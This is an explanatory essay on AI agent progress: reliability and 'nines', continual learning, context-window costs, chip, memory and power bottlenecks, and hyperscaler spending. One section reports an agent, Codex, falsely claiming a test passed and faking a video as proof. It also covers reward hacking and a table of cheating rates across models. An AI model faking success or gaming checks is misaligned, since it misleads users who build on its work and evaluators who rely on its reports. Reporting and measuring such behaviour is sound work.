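Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a time-horizon curve alone can't distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can help. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. After allowing for this, Zhao found no model whose risk of failure clearly fell during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk may have risen. That finding depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human completion times.

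A better test is to give agents the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, the results best fit a geometric decline, which corresponds to Ord's original constant failure rate. In the other eight, performance fell abruptly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so the same agent can have different half-lives on different types of task.

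### Each extra nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He based this on about five years of work on self-driving at Tesla, during which the company gained perhaps two or three nines.

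Driverless cars performed impressively in demonstrations decades before the public could ride in them. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,850 miles. The people on board steered for the other 50 miles or so and worked the pedals throughout. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, a research agency of the US military.

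Self-driving cars then took much longer to develop than some forecasts had predicted. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo reached that scale partly by limiting what its cars have to handle on their own, since they stay within approved areas and can request advice from remote staff.

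In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) expects coding agents to follow the same path. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means removing nine tenths of the remaining failures. Gorman says that in safety-critical software this is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. So people who see an agent build a web browser that more or less works are wrong to assume that a dependable one is months away.

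This rule of thumb comes from experience and gives no time per nine. Under Ord's original formula, each extra nine divides the horizon by about ten, and restoring it takes 3.3 doublings. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that a nine would take about two years. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November, it would take one. At that faster rate, if an agent now has an even chance of completing a 27-hour task, its successors would reach 99% on such tasks in about 22 months, or about three years if k is 0.6. These dates assume that the trend continues and that no tasks stay out of reach for some other reason. But they show that progress could be much faster than it was for cars, even if each nine takes equal effort.

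Karpathy's view of agents changed quickly. In October 2025 he said "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that by December he was leaving 80% of his coding to them, up from about 20% in November. In February 2026 he described giving an agent a short request for a video analysis dashboard. It worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. The same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

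Karpathy still advised anyone with important code to watch agents "like a hawk". Their errors were now wrong assumptions rather than syntax mistakes, and they kept building on those assumptions without checking or asking, so one early mistake could spoil a long task. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* adds that he thought agents still needed human direction, judgment and oversight. Agents evidently became very useful to a watchful expert long before they were reliable enough to work alone. A driverless car has no such intermediate stage, though driver assistance comes close.

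### When an agent wrongly reports success

If an agent admits that it failed, the user has to spend time doing the task another way. Falsely reporting success can do much more harm, because the user may build on the result.

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from 2025 in which the programmer Dan Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for proof and got a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had faked the video by building an artificial browser environment to show the expected result. The next change Codex named was the right one. Luu thought the agent had saved a lot of time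 overall, but only a suspicious user with the skill to repeat the test would have discovered that the video was fake.

Training can produce such cheating, often called reward hacking. If the score depends only on a check, a trick that satisfies the check earns as much as honest work, so training makes the trick more likely too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Evaluators who miss it will also overestimate reliability.

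Rates of cheating differ enormously between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures that Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarises:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ nearly 80-fold between models in use at the same time, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants the rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. With 20 opportunities a day, at Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every six days and Fable 5.2 almost daily.

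A lower rate of false success reports doesn't shorten the checking unless people decide to check less. If each check takes half an hour and one report in ten is false, a reviewer finds a false one about every five hours. At a rate of 0.8%, finding one takes more than 60 hours. Checking everything is then worthwhile only where catching a failure is worth that much work. A reviewer who has seen 100 good results in a row may also check the next one less carefully.

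### Where unreliability costs little

Low reliability matters much less if a computer can check the work. An agent that usually fails can still be useful if it can try many times and a reliable, easy-to-run test identifies the success, as with the agents that made about 150 scored attempts at improving small models.

Checking each step helps even more than checking the result. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the agent can check only the final result and must start over whenever it is wrong, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If a test catches each error as it happens, the agent repeats only the failed steps and needs about 1,010 steps on average.

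Computer-checked proofs work this way. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an error and nothing had caught mistakes, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 36 million. With the checker, length was no obstacle, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

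Retrying a task helps only if another attempt has a real chance of going differently. Retries could not have raised GPT-5's success rate on METR's tasks near its horizon much above two thirds, because it always failed at about a third of them. Retrying also requires that mistakes can be undone. An agent can rewrite a faulty program in a private copy repeatedly, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.

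## Can AI systems learn on the job?

A person who fails at a task usually does a little better next time, but an AI agent that tries again a week later normally starts from the same point because its weights don't change as it works. Dwarkesh Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025 that this lack of continual learning was a huge bottleneck to getting useful work out of AI.

### Patel's argument

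Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to help produce the podcast. The tools cleaned up transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped write essays. Patel rated the results five out of ten, even though short jobs that begin and end with text should suit a language model perfectly. Patel also found no way to coach the models to do better, whereas the podcast's human editors improved because they noticed small things for themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked.

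Patel thinks employees in most jobs are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A released model can't do this, since its weights are fixed and users can change only its instructions. Its usefulness in any one job therefore stalls, however capable it was at the start. Patel compares relying on instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, even though no set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker.

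Models learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about the style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into a summary. Afterwards, it would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

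Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. By the same reasoning, Patel expected enormous effects once AI can learn on the job, because copies of one model could work in many jobs at once and pool what they learned.

In December 2025 Patel added that the solution would probably come gradually. Companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and it would be real progress, but reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel also did not expect the first company to pull far ahead, because rivals would work out how the feature was built and copy it, and because experience has diminishing returns. After the first 1,000 AI consultants had each learned a lot from their work, the millionth would see little that was new.

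Some critics thought Patel had given up on the tools too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, pointed out that a hundred hours is little compared with the years employers and schools spend training a person. A user could give the model good examples in the right style, or write the reason for an improvement in the code comments, where the agent would see it again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought something else usually held agents back first. In mid-2025, agents failed at three-hour programming tasks mostly because they got confused or were poor at working independently, and a year at the company would not have fixed that.

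### Why updating the weights is hard

Continuing to train the model while it works is the obvious remedy, but this can overwrite old skills because all of the model's skills are spread over the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny models over 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how learning a new job can damage performance on an old one. Suppose the model answers a + b on the first job, where the right answer is 2, and a on the second, where the right answer is 3. After training on the first job, both weights might be 1. Training on the second job alone then raises a to 3 but doesn't change b, which has no effect on that job. The second answer is now right, but the first has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both jobs right, and training on examples of both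 jobs would produce them. Developers also mix old examples into the training of real models, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

How much a model forgets depends on what it learns and how. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes a small model trained with reinforcement learning on four closely related skills, one after another: mathematics, science, tool use and coding. Its average over ten tests rose from 61.6 to 69.9, and its mathematics scores kept improving after the mathematics training had ended. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from Berkeley, took a small model through tool use, finance and biology, which are less closely related. It showed that a system can forget even when its weights are frozen. One method changed only the model's instructions, and the finance score rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once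 the method began to optimise for biology.

Another method in the Berkeley study trained the model to stay close to its previous version. The model ended at or above its starting scores on all three subjects, but the method worked poorly when facts changed. As the model learned from three monthly rounds of Wikipedia edits, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better but did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where luck decides much of the score. A real job can involve new skills, changed facts and noisy results in the same week, and none of the eight methods handled all three well.

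Feedback is also scarce. An editor who gets comments on two videos a week receives about 50 sets of comments in six months. That is enough for a person, who can change a habit after one remark, but reinforcement learning usually needs many scored attempts at the same task. Greenblatt considered this a difference of degree. People also learn by noticing when something went well or badly, and in his view models do this less efficiently because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience. Both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that ordinary retraining with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

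Finally, each user would need different weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, separate copies for a million users would fill a million terabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. If d is 8,192 and r is 32, W holds 67 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 524,000, less than 1% as many. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing recipes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

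If a model learned from every user, malicious users could also easily teach it bad behaviour. The safety tests its developer ran before release might no longer apply to it.

### What it costs to keep everything in context

The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and put the model's experience into its context window, the text it can process at one time. Models already learn this way within a session, so a long enough window might let one session last for months.

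A longer context requires more memory and more computation. To avoid repeating work, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of one) in each of its layers. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the context. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) notes that it can quickly take up more memory than the model's weights. With standard attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, the model also compares every token with all earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

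For example, a model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, for a total of about a third of a megabyte per token. The table combines these sizes with estimates of how much experience fits into a context, from Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. The estimates assume that a screen recording produces 500 tokens a second and that everything a worker reads and thinks in a day, written out as text, comes to 100,000 tokens.

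| Context length | Screen recording | Reading and thought as text | KV cache | Pairs of tokens to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days | 0.33 terabytes | 0.5 trillion |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days | 3.3 terabytes | 50 trillion |
| 35 million tokens | 19 hours | about a year | 11.5 terabytes | 612 trillion |

At a million tokens, the cache takes up more than twice as much memory as the weights, and each user needs a separate one. The cache saves the model from repeating old comparisons, but the model still compares each new token with everything before it. More efficient forms of attention reduce the memory and computation needed. Even so, cost led Google DeepMind not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in 10 million tokens, according to Epoch AI.

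The largest context windows in January 2026 held 1 to 2 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. If they keep growing at that rate, they will be able to hold a year of work in text form between early 2028 and early 2030. It would take much longer for them to hold a year of screen recordings.

A model may also use a long context badly. On Vending-Bench, which tests models on running a simulated vending machine business, some lost track of what they were doing and lost a lot of money long before their context windows were full. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks engineers can fix this. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that quality can drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones. Training on longer contexts should help, but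 it costs more.

### How much agents gain from experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much of the possible benefit agents get from experience. In one of their six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. An agent that learns the labels early needs fewer searches later, until a change halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date. Each system also does every question with no memory of the others, and the gain from experience is

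gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has captured a quarter of the available improvement. The best result across all six tests was 25.4%, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the simplest method, keeping the whole history in context. The same model captured 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. The most expensive system, which maintained a "playbook" of lessons, captured only 8.6%. But Mem0, a commercial memory tool, did about as well as full context with the same model.

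More advanced models were not better learners. Claude Opus 4.7, though newer than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. The margins of error are about four points each, so the gap between the Claude models could be chance, but the gap between the Gemini models probably isn't. Models commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues tested models from early 2026 and no method that updates weights.

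*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared context with weight updates. A small open model attempted a series of related tasks in each of four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. It attempted each task before learning from it. The table gives the average success rate for the best version of each approach.

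| What the model carried over | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Updated weights | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context brought most of the benefit. The final gain of 2.2 points is small enough to be chance, but adding reinforcement learning improved the average under all four ways of choosing what to keep in context, so the combination probably helps. The weight updates also benefited from the model making 16 attempts at each task in every round. Few workplaces could offer that, because it would mean, for example, commissioning 16 edits of the same video to compare them.

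With past attempts in context, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, which saved time, but it also began to skip checks that each new task needed. On the last database task in one series, it submitted an answer immediately in all 16 attempts, while the model without this experience always tested a query first. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. New employees can also become careless once a job feels familiar. In an agent, this would make the reliability problem worse.

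Written notes have a similar weakness. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons agents wrote for themselves often helped with similar tasks but did harm elsewhere, because the lessons were too general. An agent might learn that one customer wants short reports and then shorten everyone's. Narrowing a lesson to the cases it fits often kept the benefit and reduced the harm.

Storing memories in a model's weights causes a different kind of error. In *Route to Remember* (2026), a model that stored facts about its users in its weights answered more questions correctly than any of the text-based memories. But it gradually forgot older facts, and it made up answers when it had no record of something. Checking its answers against a text record and rewriting them where necessary raised accuracy by 6.2 points. The methods fail on different questions, so a working system will probably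 need more than one.

### New designs and regular retraining

Some researchers want to build learning into the model itself. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds to a frozen main model a small memory module that updates its weights whenever it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that protect older knowledge. HOPE, a test model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks.

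Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. Google also did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in a real setting. The Berkeley study tested a different design, which adjusts some weights as it reads each input, and found that it hardly helped the model learn new tasks.

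Regular retraining on experience from work needs no new design. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, expected companies to start by adding new data from real jobs every week, then every day, and to find something more elegant later. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million, already sells a version of this, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. Customers connect an open model to their work software, and the platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts.

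Retraining suits a company whose staff do the same kind of work thousands of times, but it is less useful to a manager with one assistant and 50 comments to give it. Trajectory has customers and investors, which is evidence of demand but not of how much the retrained models improve.

### Would better memory be enough?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the search for a special learning method is a distraction. Transformer quotes him as saying that if companies keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". A frozen model that always found the right notes would behave like an experienced colleague, and the employer wouldn't care where the experience was stored. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings.

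Lambert's case depends on models getting better at using what they store, and there are signs that they are. *When Memories Get Good* observes that earlier models brought up their notes in conversations where they weren't relevant, while newer ones can ignore an irrelevant note. The results from Mirtaheri and colleagues also support Lambert, because plain context helped far more than weight updates. The 25.4% that Asawa and colleagues measured is less encouraging. Some of their agents had access to the whole history and still failed to learn the right lesson from it, which more storage would not fix.

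Amodei takes a position close to Lambert's. He argues that a model trained on enough different tasks already knows more than any employee, and that a million tokens of context can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks these might be enough for AI to match the best human experts, though he isn't sure. He says engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked there for a year, because it learns what it needs by reading the code.

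Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is itself a written record of the project. An editor's sense of what an audience enjoys isn't written down anywhere. Even in programming, familiarity with a codebase can help people a lot, as the tenfold gap between METR's engineers and its contractors suggests. A model reads much faster than a contractor, so it may catch up sooner. Test results are mixed. Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing from experience of a codebase in the test by Asawa and colleagues, while context raised the success rate of the much weaker model used by Mirtaheri and colleagues from 13% to 39%. Perhaps a strong model can read what it needs afresh each time, as Amodei suggests, or perhaps Sonnet 4.6 failed to learn from its experience.

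Lambert's approach therefore depends on how much of a job people can put into text. Firms could record more meetings and write down more of their reasoning, which would also help new human employees. But some skills, such as playing the saxophone, may be hard to put into words.

### The prediction for 2026

Anthropic's staff have been the most optimistic that continual learning will be solved soon. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei was less specific in February 2026, when he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also gave about even odds that within one to two years, or perhaps three, AI would match a video editor with six months' experience.

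By early December 2026, the published evidence was against Douglas. In June, the best system Asawa and colleagues tested achieved a quarter of the available improvement. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) stated that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". In Mirtaheri and colleagues' November experiment, the model failed almost half the tasks even with both kinds of learning.

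These tests cover between 20 and 90 tasks in a row, so they can't show what would happen over six months in a job. Nobody has published results on learning from experience for the strongest models of November 2026, and a company could have a better method that it hasn't released. But a company with a satisfying solution would have every reason to sell it, so we should have seen one in products by now.

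Patel's forecast for 2026 has done better. Developers now sell products they describe as continual learning, which seem to be real progress but are well short of the human level. Amodei's forecast is still open. In a 2025 reply to Patel, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave a reason not to dismiss it. He argued that such a limitation can hold until someone discovers a trick that removes it, as happened when reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length.

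### Missing ability or slow adoption?

If models are as capable as their test scores suggest, businesses should be giving them far more work. Patel argues that businesses aren't doing so because the models lack the abilities most jobs require, and he dismisses slow adoption as an excuse. Firms hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes months to become useful and may turn out to be a bad choice. An AI with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already worked well.

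In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, however capable the models are, because adoption is slow. Like Patel, they say that current designs can't gain new skills from experience without further training, and that this is an open research problem. If someone solved it, Patel would expect businesses to adopt a system that could do this very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect a long wait.

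Amodei gives evidence that adoption causes some delay by itself. Individual developers and small start-ups start using Claude Code many months before large companies do. All of them can buy the same product, so the model's abilities can't explain the difference. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to justify the cost and plan how thousands of developers will use it. But the delay Amodei describes lasts months, far less than decades.

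Revenue fits neither explanation neatly. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025, and it added a few billion more in January 2026. Customers evidently buy quickly when a product is useful to them. But by Patel's estimate, employers pay over $50 trillion a year in wages, about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025. Patel takes a gap this large as proof that the models are nowhere near as capable as office workers. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because revenue that kept growing tenfold a year would close it in less than four years, though Amodei expects the growth to slow. Spending on AI also doesn't show how much more productive the customers have become, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

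OpenAI's records of its own staff come closest to separating the two explanations. Its researchers face few of the obstacles that slow adoption at a large customer, yet in October 2026 their agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Slow adoption can't explain that, so the agents still lacked some ability, though not necessarily continual learning. Their success rate had nearly tripled since March, most likely because OpenAI trained better models in between, as Greenblatt and Amodei would have expected.

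## Do chips, power or data set the pace?

Better models have usually needed more computing power to train, and agents need still more of it to run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If both rates continue, the biggest training runs will take up a growing share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

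Chip growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's supply grew quickly in the same period. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

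### How the chip shortage moves

An AI chip has three main components. Logic dies do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many chips the industry can make.

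Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the shortage moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, and memory then became the limit. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for two thirds of the increase.

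Memory makers can't easily catch up, because each new chip carries more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and HBM is harder to make. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that HBM takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with the next version. A factory that switches to HBM therefore produces much less memory, which raises the price of phones and laptops.

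Samsung has sold all the HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027. It expects the shortage to get worse that year and last into 2028, the Russian technology site CNews reports. SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both companies benefit if customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early, but customers are acting as if they believe the forecasts. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines.

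Packaging is tight again too. In late October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described waits of up to eight months for manufacturing tools. Testing is another constraint, since Nvidia's current chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and its target for 2027 at 227,000. If TSMC meets that target and each wafer carries more computing power, packaging could keep up with recent growth.

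Logic has been easier to get, because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs for it. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A quarter of the smartphone production on TSMC's 3-nanometre process could instead yield about 700,000 Rubin chips, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by The Decoder. But SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of that process to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would leave less capacity to take from other buyers. After that, growth will depend mostly on new factories.

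TSMC was slow to add production capacity. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* explains that if demand for AI collapses, TSMC will be left with idle production lines, as it was after the surge in technology spending during the pandemic. Doubts about whether AI will be profitable can therefore cause a chip shortage years later, even if the doubts turn out to be wrong.

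### Why running agents takes so much memory

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. The two can differ because a chip that runs a model spends much of its time moving data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) approximates the time for each stage as

t = max(t_compute, t_bandwidth)

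Here t_compute is the time spent on calculations and t_bandwidth is the time spent moving data in and out of memory. The calculations and transfers can happen at once, so only the longer time matters.

A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory for each one. The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, take up 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read in about 0.9 milliseconds. Hundreds of users can share each reading of the weights, but each user has a separate KV cache, a store that grows with the length of the context. For an agent with a long context, reading the cache can take longer than the calculations, in which case faster calculation doesn't help. Memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, which helps to explain why agents have gained more than the number of chips suggests.

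Long contexts still greatly reduce the number of tokens that chips can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of some agents' work, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, and supply 3.4-fold. If the two started equal, demand would be almost nine times supply after two years. In practice, prices would rise and many users would switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly. The demand figures are also rough, because they combine tokens from small, cheap models with those from large ones, and Epoch AI's estimates of the total range from 200 million to 4 billion a second.

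### Power and building time

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that set the standard in 2023. The biggest sites now need close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

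Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so either another site will overtake Hyperion or growth will have slowed.

The main problem with electricity is how long it takes to get. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, but a utility may need longer to add the power lines, substations and generators the site needs. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, told developers of large sites that they might wait up to seven years for a connection.

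Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site. Musk's company ran gas turbines at its first Colossus site while it waited for more grid power. Such turbines pollute the local air, often cost more to run than grid power, and have their own waiting lists. But AI companies can afford expensive electricity. A $30,000 chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, would use about $1,050 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying three times as much for power would cost far less than leaving the chip idle. A company can also build where power is available sooner, so a seven-year wait in Virginia need not delay its plans by that long.

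### How long can spending keep growing?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle pay for much of this construction. Since 2023 their combined capital spending has grown about 70% a year, but the cash their businesses generate has grown only 23% a year, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their spending would exceed the cash they generate around the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

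Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trends projected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during its latest quarter and that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, 28% less than a year earlier.

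A company can run out of free cash while still making a profit, because it pays for a data centre at once but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates profit. All five companies were profitable in June. Investors have also been willing to lend. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five had already raised $255 billion that year, more than twice the total for 2025.

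The five companies expect to spend about $750 billion on AI data centres in 2026. To estimate how long this growth in spending could last, we can assume that their spending and cash flow both start at that level and keep growing at 70% and 23% a year, respectively.

| Year | Spending | Cash flow | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
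| 2030 | $6.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

Investors supplied $255 billion in less than half a year, so they could probably cover the gap in 2027. The gap in 2030 would be about a seventh of annual US GDP. Spending can therefore grow at the recent rate for another year or two, but it will have to slow before 2030 unless AI brings in far more revenue.

### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown?

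Some forecasters conclude that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. They argue that progress has depended on exceptionally fast growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. Neither can keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, because the largest projects would need too much of the world's money, chips and electricity. By then, either AI will be able to drive further progress itself or progress will slow.

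AI companies can delay reaching the limit on chip supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. But a company that started with a tenth of the total and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would own every AI chip in the world in just under five years.

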